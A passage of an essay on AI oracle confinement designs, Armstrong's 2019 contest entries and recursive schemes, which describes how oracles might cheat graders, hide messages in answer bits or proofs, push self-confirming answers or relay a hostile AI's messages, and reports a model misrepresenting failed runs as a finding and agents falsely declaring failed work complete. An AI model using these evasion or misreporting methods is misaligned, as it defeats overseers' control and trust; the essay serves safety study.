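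Each list in the experiment held 14 randomly chosen companies. The profit rule implies that about two-thirds of such lists pass, because their lowest-numbered company is even. Armstrong's small neural network was more accurate when naming a company had no effect on profits, since it then only had to find the lowest number on the list.

How much a failed question matters depends on why someone asked it. The answer "company 2" serves an investor well, because company 2 does make the most money once the oracle has named it, but the same answer would mislead a regulator who wants to know which company is strongest.

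Armstrong thinks the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Suppose a film studio with 32 scripts asks the oracle which one it will produce, then produces whichever one the oracle names. Every answer comes true, so the oracle is equally accurate whichever script it names. This leaves it 5 bits of free choice, which it could use to send part of a message if it cared at all about later episodes.

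For an oracle that might care slightly about the future, Armstrong advised shortening the list further and avoiding questions with several close contenders. If the best answer earns 1 and the runner-up earns 0.2, an oracle that names the runner-up to send a message loses most of its reward. For a counterfactual oracle, he suggested allowing fewer significant figures in the answer, which has the same effect.

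### Four oracles in a toy world

Armstrong later compared four designs in a simulation. The oracle forecasts a number x between −5 and 5, and the world then produces an outcome y, which depends on the forecast. The penalty is (x − y)². The average outcome is

- 2x + 2 when x is at most −1
- x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 when x is at least 1.

Two forecasts, −2 and 4, come true on average, but their outcomes vary by chance, with standard deviations of 1 and 4 respectively, so the expected penalties are 1 and 16. The best honest forecast is −2.5, which leads to an outcome of exactly −3 and a penalty of 0.25. Armstrong also added a cheat at 2.5, which represents an answer that avoids any penalty by hacking the set-up or tricking a person.

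| Design | Forecasts allowed | Where it settles | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Any from −5 to 5 | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1 | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Counterfactual | Any from −5 to 5 | 1 | 1 on erased runs |

The deluded oracle ignores its own influence. It forecasts the average of all past outcomes, and in the runs that settled at 4 or −5, it did worse after settling than while still learning. The low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oracles each try every forecast on their list, then stick with the one with the lowest average penalty. The counterfactual oracle learns only from erased runs, in which the world receives a zero instead of its forecast. It correctly learns that the average outcome in those runs is 1, and the remaining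 penalty is due to chance variation. But if people read a forecast of 1, the average outcome is 2.

Going from 11 forecasts to 101 adds only 3.2 bits. The longer list includes the best honest forecast, −2.5, but it also includes the cheat, which the oracle chooses. With the short list, the oracle gives an honest but less accurate forecast, with a penalty of 1 instead of 0.25.

The short list worked because it happened to leave out the cheat, 2.5. A list in steps of one half would have only 21 entries but would still include it. Armstrong had placed the cheat himself and made it rare, but people writing real lists would not know which answers are dangerous or how common they are. If one possible answer in 1,000 were dangerous and people filled the list at random, a list of 32 would have a 3% chance of including at least one dangerous answer, and a list of 1,024 would have a 64% chance.

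## Which questions have answers that can be checked later?

Both designs can use only questions whose correct answer is available to the grader before the episode ends. Some answers are available within seconds, while others never become available.

| How the outcome arrives | Example | Typical wait | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer checks the answer | A proof of a stated theorem | Seconds to hours | Putting the theorem into formal language |
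| By itself | A share price, an election | Days to months | The wait |
| Only if someone pays for it | Whether a treatment works | Months to years | The cost of the trial |
| As a judgement | Which research project did better | About a year | Judges disagree |
| Too late to use | The sea level in 2100 | Decades | Nobody can keep an episode open that long |
| Never | Whether a different leader would have avoided a war | No end | There is nothing to observe |

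### Outcomes that arrive by themselves

Questions about share prices and election results mainly need careful wording. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit the counterfactual oracle to quantities that people can specify carefully and in full, and the grader reads the result from a source they chose beforehand. "Who will win the election?" doesn't specify whose count decides the result or what happens if a recount continues after the episode ends. It is much safer to ask, "Whom will the electoral commission's website name as the winner at noon on 1 December?"

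Many questions like these also have answers that are already known. A developer can take a language model whose training text stops at a certain date, ask it about an election held after that date, and grade the forecast at once. Rewarding the model for good forecasts is a form of reinforcement learning. The developer doesn't need to erase the forecast, because it can't change the result of an election that has already happened.

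Each settled question provides only a little training signal, since a single outcome is mostly luck. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that predicts 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21, and one that predicts 60% has an expected squared error of 0.22. On any one question, the 60% model does worse by 0.07 if the event happens, but better by 0.13 if it doesn't. It takes about 340 such questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. A developer can run through 340 archived questions in an afternoon, but would need about 34,000 live questions at a 1% erasure probability.

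Training on an archive also has weaknesses. If a news story from after the election slips into the training text, the model can score well by remembering the result. Old questions may differ from the ones people ask now, and old records don't determine whether the model will forecast the real world or the world as it would be without its forecast. So a model trained on an archive still needs some erasures.

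### Outcomes that somebody has to produce

A medical trial has no result until somebody runs it, so if a counterfactual oracle is asked whether a treatment will work, somebody has to run a trial every time the oracle's answer is erased.

A low-bandwidth oracle has a different problem, because people read every answer and the answer can affect whether they check it. Suppose a clinic asks whether a treatment works and tests it only if the oracle says "yes". A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an untested "no" also earns 0. The oracle will then say "yes" even if the treatment has only a 1% chance of working, since "yes" earns 0.01 on average and "no" earns nothing. If the clinic instead counts every untested "no" as correct, the oracle can earn 1 each time by saying "no".

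The decision to run a trial therefore can't depend on the oracle's answer. The clinic could pick one treatment in 20 at random before reading any answers, and test it whatever the answer is. At £1 million a trial, this would cost an average of £50,000 a question.

Checking an oracle's choice of the best treatment on a list is even more expensive. A grader can use stock market results to rank every company on a list for free, but ranking 32 treatments takes 32 trials. Comparing the oracle's choice with one random alternative takes two.

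### Outcomes that are a matter of judgement

Sometimes an outcome can only be judged by opinion. If a funder asks which research project is most likely to succeed and then funds only that one, she has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong's funding example provides a comparison by also funding a second team chosen at random. In the version he wrote with O'Rourke, the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice did than the random one, and that judgment can be entirely subjective.

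Suppose judges score each project out of 100 at the end of the year. The score is the project's true quality, q, plus a common factor, c, that raises or lowers every score that year (a generous panel, say), plus an error, e, particular to that project. If the oracle picks A and the random rival is B, the reward is

R = (q_A + c + e_A) − (q_B + c + e_B) = q_A − q_B + e_A − e_B

The common factor cancels out. Because B is random, q_B averages out to the quality of a typical project, whichever project the oracle names. So the oracle does best by naming the project with the highest expected quality.

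The rival also adds noise. Suppose true quality varies between projects with a standard deviation of 10, and judging errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The rival's quality and the two judging errors then give the reward a variance of 100 + 100 + 100 = 300, or a standard deviation of 17.3. If the judges scored A alone, the reward would contain only one error, but it would also contain the common factor. The comparison is less noisy only if the common factor has a standard deviation above about 14. If it is smaller than that, the funder is paying for a second project that makes the reward noisier.

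For research, it is realistic to assume that quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe how NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and repeated the exercise in 2021. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

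With that much noise, an oracle whose choice is two standard deviations above average, in the top 2% or so, would still lose to a random rival about one time in eight. That is tolerable for finding out whether the oracle is any good, but a much bigger problem for fine-tuning. To tell apart two oracles whose choices differ by 2 points on average, the funder would need about 600 comparisons for each, which would take six years per oracle at 100 comparisons a year.

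The second grant goes to a random project, which may still produce something. If a typical project is worth half as much as the oracle's choice, half of that grant is wasted. As with the trials, the funder could pay for rival projects in only a random tenth of cases and give no reward in the rest.

How she turns the comparison into a reward also matters. In *Contest*, Armstrong gives the low-bandwidth oracle a fixed reward if the judges prefer its team to the random one. This favours safe choices. A project sure to be slightly above average wins more than half the time, while one with a 20% chance of curing a disease and an 80% chance of achieving nothing wins only about a fifth of the time. Rewarding the margin of victory could favour the riskier project instead, provided the judges' scale goes high enough to reflect the value of a cure.

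The counterfactual oracle needs a different arrangement, because after an erasure nobody may see which team it named. Armstrong has the funder commit to choosing two teams at random in that case, funding both for a year and comparing them. The oracle has to name the team that would most consistently outperform the others. With a million teams, however, the random draw would almost never include the named team, so there would be almost nothing to grade. Since a counterfactual oracle can give long answers, it could instead forecast a score for every team, and the grader could check the forecasts for the two that were funded.

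In both versions the oracle predicts what the judges will think of a project, which may differ from how good it is. If a polished final report easily impresses them, the oracle will favour teams that write polished reports. Better judges help, but they need more time. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' own authors grade the results. The study covered only two papers because this kind of grading takes experts days.

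Letting the AI grade its own work would be easy but unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 641 of 849 failed runs by ten models working in one coding tool ended with a message that the work was complete.

### Outcomes that come too late, or never

Armstrong's contest rules required a reward by the end of the episode, so the grader has to estimate any result that isn't known by then. An oracle asked about the sea level in 2100 would in practice predict the grader's estimate, which might be the output of a climate model next year. That prediction may still be useful, but it is about the climate model and only indirectly about the sea level.

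Early estimates can also favour the wrong answer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes tests of models from 2024 and 2025 in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. A grader that scored the ideas before they were carried out would have rewarded the model for an advantage its finished projects didn't have.

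Some long waits for answers could be shortened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the argument that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold medicine back, because trials take years for regulatory and safety reasons. They start from this argument and ask whether drug testing could be made faster, including by simulation. Faster trials would make more medical questions usable for an oracle, as would simulated trials if they were accurate enough.

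Questions about what would have happened otherwise have no outcome to check. Nobody can observe what a factory would have earned this year if its owners hadn't closed it. An owner with 200 similar factories could close ten at random and compare them with the others. That would be expensive, and it would answer the question only for the average factory, not for any particular one. This method can't answer a question about a single war.

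### Disasters that destroy the grader

An oracle has no reason to warn people about a disaster that would destroy its grader. Suppose there is a probability d of such a disaster. No grade arrives if it happens, so the reward is the same whatever the oracle said. Taking that reward as zero, the expected reward for a counterfactual oracle is

ε × [(1 − d) × (average score if the grader survives) + d × 0]

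The oracle can improve only the first term, so its best answer is the expected outcome given that the grader survives.

Suppose someone asks an oracle how many households will be without electricity on 15 January. The number would normally be about 10,000, but there is a 2% chance that the grid will collapse, cutting power to 20 million households and the grader. The expected number is 0.98 × 10,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000, or 409,800. But the oracle's best answer is 10,000, because it is graded only if the grid doesn't collapse. If someone asks for the probability of a collapse, its best answer is zero for the same reason.

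Less extreme disasters cause a milder version of the same error. If the grader has a probability s of surviving the disaster, and always survives otherwise, the oracle does best to report a probability of

ds / (ds + 1 − d)

If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, the oracle will give it a 5.3% chance when the grader has a 50% chance of surviving it, and 1.1% when the grader has a 10% chance. The worse the disaster, the more the oracle understates its probability. Less extreme events can cause the same error. If a company's share price disappears from the grader's source when the company goes bankrupt, the oracle will forecast prices as if bankruptcy were impossible.

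Sometimes a simple rule is enough, such as telling the grader in advance to treat 48 hours without data as a "yes" to the question of whether the grid has collapsed. This works as long as the grader still has power, so it helps to keep copies in several countries. People can also ask about early warning signs. An oracle can earn a reward for predicting how many cases laboratories will confirm next week, even though it can't earn one for predicting a pandemic that ends civilisation.

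The reward for a missing grade matters even more for a low-bandwidth oracle, because people act on its answers. Under the squared-error rule, zero is a perfect score, so if a missing grade also earned zero, an oracle choosing between plans would have a reason to name the one most likely to disable the grader. Scoring answers from 0 to 1, with 0 for a missing grade, removes that incentive.

They don't help if something takes over the grader instead of destroying it. A commenter on *Contest* imagined a hostile AI that is about to emerge and would give the oracle the maximum reward. If one of the plans on the list would stop that AI, the oracle would get the most reward by recommending a different one.

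### Answers that a computer can check at once

Mathematical proofs are the most favourable case. Proofs written in the language Lean are detailed enough for a computer to check every step, so checking them requires no trial or panel. Reading a proof also doesn't affect whether it is valid.

Proofs can be graded without erasure. Erasure exists because people normally want to read an answer long before anyone can check it. With a proof, the checker can grade the answer, the oracle can receive its reward, and the episode can end before anyone reads it. People can then use every graded answer, so an oracle that needs 1,000 grades needs only 1,000 questions.

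Failed attempts also do little harm, because the checker rejects them. A theorem-prover that succeeded only 9% of the time could therefore be extremely valuable, while a forecaster with the same success rate would be useless if nobody knew which of its forecasts were right.

Two problems remain. There are many ways to write the same proof, and the checker gives them all the same score, so the oracle could hide a message in a valid proof without being scored lower. People could avoid this by looking only at the checker's verdict, as with Christiano's filter, but they would then learn that the theorem is true without learning why. The checker also doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the one people had in mind, so somebody has to compare the two.

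Much important mathematics now passes such checks. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine problems posed by Paul Erdős and wrote its proofs in Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which comes with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous open problem in mathematics, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*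 (Aaronson, 2026). A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read it.

General-purpose systems, not restricted oracles, produced the OpenAI and Anthropic results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each OpenAI result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI's announcement of one such general-purpose model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI also promotes the model for filling in online forms and updating customer records, but writing a proof requires neither ability. A counterfactual oracle of equal skill could earn its reward for the same proofs, so needing a checkable answer would hardly limit it in this field.

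Even in mathematics, instant grading covers only part of the work. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the 372 results, or about 156, had a complete Lean certificate, while the rest still depended on expert readers. Four days after the release, they also noted that people had not yet compared the formal statements with the original problems. The share of checkable work is likely to grow because AI can increasingly translate mathematics into formal language itself. In November 2026, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, described this development as changing the field.

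Whether people understand a proof is harder to check than whether it is correct. Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the October proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked GPT-6 Astra to explain one component, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. A restricted oracle could have supplied the proof, but its users give up this kind of follow-up conversation, and proof checkers can't verify an explanation.

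After proofs, computer programs are the easiest answers to check, because an automatic test can often score them. Kirgis and colleagues list several research projects that use such tests. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes algorithms, a program scores each one, and the best advance to the next round. The model's role is close to that of an oracle whose answers are graded instantly. Other agents have searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beaten the human baseline. They were scored on training speed and the quality of the trained model. Developers can also use scores like these as training rewards, without waiting for real-world outcomes.

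Testing a program is riskier than checking a proof because the grader has to run the program, whereas a proof checker only reads the proof. A malicious program could attack the machine that tests it. Passing tests also proves less, because a program can pass every test people thought to write and still fail on a case they missed.

### How much open-ended work is there to lose?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, restricting an oracle to checkable questions sacrifices less usefulness than it seems to, because today's unrestricted systems wouldn't do the remaining work well either.

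The study by Kirgis and colleagues is one of their main pieces of evidence. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but Kirgis and colleagues rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Lack of feedback doesn't fully explain this, because the agents got dozens of AI reviews of their drafts. None of the reviews recommended acceptance, and many raised the same faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So a better supply of grades might not be enough to make a system, oracle or not, good at this kind of research.

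Office work shows a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Newer models took the test in November, and none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the employee standard, according to Epoch's follow-up article on the November results (Hong, 2026).

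Epoch's tests also show that people can grade open-ended work if they write detailed criteria and mark the results by hand. An oracle could therefore be used for such work, though grading it would take a lot of labor. The restriction is a bigger obstacle when the work needs revision. A draft that meets 65% of the criteria is still useful to someone who can send it back with comments several times, but with a restricted oracle, each revision is a new question that needs its own grade.

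The oracle's position is also protected only while this gap lasts. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare AI work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Someone who used a restricted oracle instead of an agent would have given up about one of these projects in 40 at first, and nearly one in six once Fable 5 was the alternative.

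## How much useful work can cleverly chosen questions recover?

Some years before Armstrong's designs, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligence while still benefiting from it, in *Leakproofing the Singularity Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem* (2012). Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe how he ranked levels of communication, from unrestricted conversation to none. He recommended a middle level, at which people ask only "safe questions", meaning questions that a human could answer without the superintelligence's help. For example, a researcher with two possible cures for cancer could ask which to pursue first. Yampolskiy argued that the answer would speed up the search but wouldn't really change the outcome, because the researcher could have found the better treatment anyway.

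By that definition, a safe question can only save time. If exactly one of the two cures works and each takes five years to test, a researcher who picks at random needs seven and a half years on average, and one with a good oracle needs five. The saving grows with the number of candidates. Finding the one that works among 100 by testing them one after another would take about 250 years on average, so a person could answer the question unaided only in principle.

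Yampolskiy's claim about the outcome is harder to accept. If both cures work, the one the researcher tests first may be the only one anybody develops, and the oracle would then have chosen which drug patients take. A safe question also gives the oracle no reason to answer honestly. Armstrong's two designs were meant to give it one, but they did not specify which questions were worth asking.

### The 2019 contest

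Armstrong ran his contest in the summer of 2019 and gave people until the end of August to post entries as comments. He offered $350 each for the best question for a counterfactual oracle and the best for a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had to name the design their entry was for. After seeing some early attempts, he added that they must also fix the length of the episode and say how to calculate the outcome. They could run the oracle only once per episode, and anyone who wanted several oracles working on one problem had to explain why that would be safe.

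Many entries failed these tests. One person proposed asking for a list of the questions people ought to ask. Armstrong asked how anyone would reward a counterfactual oracle for a list nobody had seen. Another entrant wanted advice in under 100 words from a low-bandwidth oracle but supplied no list of answers for it to choose from. In the last week of the contest, Armstrong said that some entrants clearly hadn't understood the set-up.

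Armstrong announced the winners on 17 June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize. Armstrong thought the best entries for that design automated or sped up difficult human work by having the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. He found Dai's suggestions of this kind the most useful. Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize with a forum user called William_S. Dai had proposed a way to predict crime, and William_S had proposed having the oracle critique plans. Armstrong didn't explain his choice of low-bandwidth winners further.

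Half of the remaining $300 went to a user called cousin_it for finding a flaw in the counterfactual design. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, got $50 for a recursive scheme and Christiano got $50 for criticising it. Two other entrants got $25 each.

### Predicting work that people would have done

Dai's first entry asks a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period. If the oracle's answer is erased, the researchers work as usual. At the end of the period, the grader uses a machine-learning model to measure how closely the oracle's predictions match the posts that readers voted highest. Dai later extended the idea to newspapers, journals and any other publication.

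Well-chosen questions can save a lot of labour. People have to do a job themselves only after an erasure, so at ε = 1% they do one job in a hundred and read predictions of the other 99. They can also build on those predictions. If the period is three months, researchers could study the predicted posts for a week and then ask again, and the oracle would predict what people who had read the first batch would write next. On average they would get 99 batches before an erasure, or roughly 25 years of posts in about two years.

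That figure assumes an oracle that can already forecast research well. Each grade takes three months to arrive, so collecting even 50 would take more than 12 years. A developer would have to train the oracle on old posts first.

The scoring rule also favours the most likely post over the most useful one. Say there is a 60% chance that the quarter's top post will be a routine survey of the field and a 40% chance that it will be an important new proof. If a match earns 1 and a miss earns 0, the oracle gets the highest expected score by writing the survey. It could also score well by writing a text that the similarity model wrongly rates as a close match, if such a text exists. Dai suggested a simpler measure of similarity in case the model wasn't secure.

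cousin_it's entry leaves the choice of subject to the future. The asker commits that if the oracle's answer disappears, she will wait a week and then write the most useful message she can to her past self. The oracle predicts that message. It might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the location of a disaster. With an ordinary forecast the asker has to think of the right question, but here she will know by the end of the week what she should have asked. If a flood hits a town that nobody was worried about, the message can name the town.

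Other entrants applied the same method to group decisions. In 2016 Ireland convened an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens, which heard from experts and the public before voting on abortion. One entry in *Contest* would have asked an oracle a year earlier how the assembly would vote. A government could use this method to learn what its citizens would think after long deliberation, without gathering them each time. It would still have to convene a real assembly after every erasure. The entrant was also uneasy about involving AI in lawmaking, and thought the question was better suited to testing an oracle than to relying on one.

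People could have produced the answers to all these entries themselves, so the gains have the same limit as those from safe questions. One commenter illustrated this with a request for an essay on coffee's importance to the American economy. The asker could have an expert write the essay after an erasure and score the oracle on similarity, but the oracle's essay would be only as good as the expert's.

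### Choosing where people should look

The best low-bandwidth entries tell people where to look and leave the rest of the work to them. Dai's "Bug Finder" asks for the most serious bug in a program. Each answer on the oracle's list pairs a location in the code with a kind of bug, such as a buffer overflow or insecure cryptography. Experts then search the chosen location for that kind of bug, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find. The question suits the design well because the oracle can't create a bug by naming its location. The experts can also finish in days, whereas a funder comparing research teams has to wait a year.

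William_S's entry, "Plan Criticism", starts with a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible objections and open questions about it. The oracle picks one item, and people pick another at random and spend a fixed time thinking about both. The oracle earns its reward if its pick proves more useful. As in Armstrong's funding example, the random pick gives the judges something to compare the oracle's pick with. Finding a fatal flaw that everyone had missed would count as very useful. If one item in 32 leads to such a flaw and a team has time for two, choosing at random gives it a one-in-16 chance of finding the flaw. The oracle could make finding it almost certain by sending 5 bits.

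In a similar entry, the oracle picks the paragraph of a research proposal that most deserves further study, and a team studies it for perhaps three months. The entry's author admitted that the oracle would look for apparent insight, which might not be real. Armstrong agreed that this would remain a problem until somebody could measure real insight.

Dai's winning crime entry uses the oracle to locate evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The list combines coordinates on the Earth with places to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search there, and if they find enough evidence, they conduct a more thorough search of whoever it implicates. The reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. Dai described the result as "a minimally intrusive police state", since it would replace mass surveillance with a few targeted searches. But this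 entry and several others need much longer lists than plan criticism does. The list sizes below are illustrative.

| Entry | What the oracle chooses from | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan criticism | 32 objections | 32 | 5 |
| Bug finding | A million lines of code and 4 kinds of bug | 4 million | 21.9 |
| Crime prediction | 10-metre squares in a city of 1,000 km², with 10 places to look in each | 100 million | 26.6 |
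| Evacuation before a disaster | Any combination of 100 neighbourhoods | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 |
| Choosing experiments | Any 10 of a million experiments | 2.8 × 10⁵³ | 177.5 |

Only plan criticism would fit under a 10-bit cap without changes. People can shorten some of the other lists of possible answers with ordinary tools. A commenter on the bug-finding entry pointed out that existing fault-locating software could narrow down where the oracle has to look. If it flagged 250 suspicious lines, there would be 1,000 possible answers, just under the 1,024 that 10 bits allow. The evacuation list is harder to shorten without ruling out the answer people need.

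The experiments entry shows how much care good grading can take. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge each would bring. A program picks three at random and tells people only which three it picked, so they run them without knowing how the oracle ranked them. Independent experts then rank the results, and the oracle earns its reward only if its order for those three matches theirs. It can't tell which three the program will pick, so it has to rank all million honestly. The program then releases the oracle's top ten in random order and deletes the rest of the ranking. The random order stops people from trying harder on the experiment the oracle ranked first, but the ten names alone carry far more information than a cautious cap would allow.

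Dai's broadest entry, "Consequentialist", has the oracle pick the best course of action from a list that people have written. People then carry out that action, wait, and reward the oracle according to how good the consequences look to a group of judges. Dai said this entry more or less covered all his other low-bandwidth entries. The list can be short, but a bad choice can do more harm than a wasted search for a bug, because people act on the choice before anyone has graded it.

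### From predictions to actions

The counterfactual oracle can also recommend actions without people listing them first. In an entry called "Superintelligent Agents", Dai proposed asking it what a committee of humans would recommend doing next, and then following the recommendation, which could be to ask the oracle another question.

Say the committee has 20 candidate actions. It asks the oracle what would happen if the committee took each one, or what score the members would give the consequences. It then asks the oracle what the members would recommend if they had seen those 20 predictions. Dai noted that the committee could build various kinds of superintelligent agent by choosing its questions well. One is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring options instead of searching for the highest-scoring one.

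The erasure rule makes this procedure dangerous, because the committee can grade a prediction about an action only by taking that action. With 20 separate draws at ε = 1%, there is an 18% chance that at least one prediction is erased, in which case the committee has to carry out a candidate action before it has compared the options. Every candidate therefore has to be an action whose consequences its members could accept, so they can't use the oracle to find out whether a plan would be a disaster.

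Dai thought his committee was about as powerful as cousin_it's message from the future, since the message could contain instructions for its reader and the committee could recommend showing somebody a message. The main difference was speed, because machinery carries out the answer directly in Dai's version, while a real person reads it first in cousin_it's. Removing that person makes the system faster and turns it into an agent. The oracle still has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but nobody can notice a bad recommendation before it takes effect.

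A series of honest predictions can become a tool for manipulation, even with people in between. In Dai's "Debate prep" entry, a political campaign asks for the transcript of a future debate, uses it to prepare its candidate, and repeats the process until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure interrupts. The oracle only predicts debates, but the campaign ends up with arguments selected to beat a particular opponent. In another of his entries, the oracle predicts how a target would respond to a hacking or phishing message. People write the messages, which Dai thought would avoid some bad side effects, and use the predictions to find one that works.

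### Hubinger's recursive scheme

Hubinger wanted answers better than an unaided person could give. His scheme in *Contest* adapts iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI by having a person answer hard questions with help from the AI's current version. A counterfactual oracle, M, answers a question, Q. If erasure happens, a person answers Q too, and can ask M about any other question along the way. An automatic system, such as a language model, then measures how far apart the two answers are:

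L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

Here M(Q) is the oracle's hidden answer, H(Q | M) is the answer of a person with access to M, d measures the distance between texts, and L is the penalty. The oracle does best when it answers as the assisted person would.

Suppose an engineer is asked whether a bridge design is safe. The engineer might ask M five subquestions, about wind, soil, traffic, steel and maintenance. M's answer about wind would imitate the answer of an engineer who had asked M smaller questions, and M would answer those in the same way. The final answer could then draw on far more work than one engineer could do in a lifetime, which takes it past the limit on safe questions.

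The scheme is also cheap. If each question leads to b subquestions, a person needs an hour to answer one, and each draw is independent, then the expected human work per question, W, is

W = ε × (1 + bW), which gives W = ε / (1 − bε)

With b = 5 and ε = 1%, that comes to about 38 seconds. The oracle answers nearly all the subquestions, so people rarely have to go more than one level down.

But this means that a person whose answer will set the oracle's grade is reading other answers from the oracle. Dai worried that M might shape its answers to subquestions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that M would optimize only its grade on the current question, and that if it optimized for more than that, any series of questions would be a problem. Another commenter described a more concrete failure, in which M could answer every question with a persuasive argument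 for giving that same argument as the answer. A person who read it in reply to a subquestion would be convinced and repeat it, so M would get a perfect score and the self-confirming answer would spread through the whole tree of questions.

Hubinger suggested rewarding M only when every subquestion had been erased as well, so that no oracle answer could influence the result. Such grades would be extremely rare. With independent draws, a question and five subquestions would all disappear together once in a trillion attempts. A shared draw would fix that, but Dai had a more basic objection. If all the subquestions are erased, people have to answer the whole tree by hand, and its size grows exponentially with its depth:

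| Levels of subquestions | Questions to answer by hand | Working years, at an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Less than a day's work |
| 3 | 156 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 19,531 | 10 |
| 10 | 12.2 million | 6,100 |

These figures assume five subquestions per question and a working year of 2,000 hours. Nobody could finish the larger trees. In the world the oracle has to predict, people run out of resources before they reach an answer, so M would have nothing useful to imitate.

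Hubinger had also proposed a compromise in which erasure becomes more likely with each level of subquestions, or grades from deeper levels count for more. The first option soon runs into the same problem. If each question has five subquestions, then once ε reaches 20%, every question answered by hand leads on average to at least one more that must be answered by hand, and the expected work grows without limit as the tree gets deeper. Dai couldn't see what the recursion added, and thought it would make more sense to predict what a few people would write after thinking about the problem for a while. Hubinger called that a good point. He had said from the start that the scheme wouldn't work unless training could produce a system that really pursued the reward it was given.

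### Messages from a hostile future system

Long predictions of what people will write have a further problem, and cousin_it won the $150 for an entry that pointed it out. The entry was about messages to one's past self, and it warned that a hostile AI might one day write them.

An honest oracle can still be dangerous. Suppose that on Monday someone asks for the message she would write next Monday. In the world where the answer is erased, a hostile AI takes over on Thursday and writes the message. The oracle predicts that text accurately. Usually the answer isn't erased, so she reads the text on Monday, and it may contain instructions that lead her to build the hostile AI days earlier than anyone would have otherwise. Dai's forum entry has the same weakness, since another AI could write some of the top posts to manipulate people. He suggested predicting a private forum inside a safety research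 team instead.

A week's warning may not help a hostile AI much, but messages can travel further back if people use oracles often. Suppose another oracle, also with a week-long range, is answering questions on the Friday before. In the world it predicts, people read the message on Monday, so its own answer may carry the same instructions back to Friday. cousin_it argued that with enough overlapping ranges, a message could travel back decades. Armstrong called this the "bucket chain". It would be especially bad if the effort to build safe AI relied on oracles, because losing their answers to an erasure would make a hostile AI more likely in the very world they had to predict.

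cousin_it concluded that high-bandwidth oracles "are dangerous and shouldn't be used". Dai thought this too sweeping. The hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain power in another, one where the erasure never happened, and an AI that cares only about its own world has no reason to. Even if some hostile AIs would make that trade, using oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances.

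Limiting what people read would make an oracle safer but less useful. A user called Gurkenglas proposed having the oracle produce many possible messages and showing people only a blurred summary. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for answering questions about a database without exposing any one person's record. In his example, a hostile AI wrote ten of 100 messages. If changing one message can alter the probability of any summary by at most 1%, changing all ten can alter it by at most about 10.5%, which gives the hostile AI very little influence. But the blurring would also remove nearly everything worth reading, and Dai pointed out that it would make all his own entries impossible.

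### Pausing after an erasure

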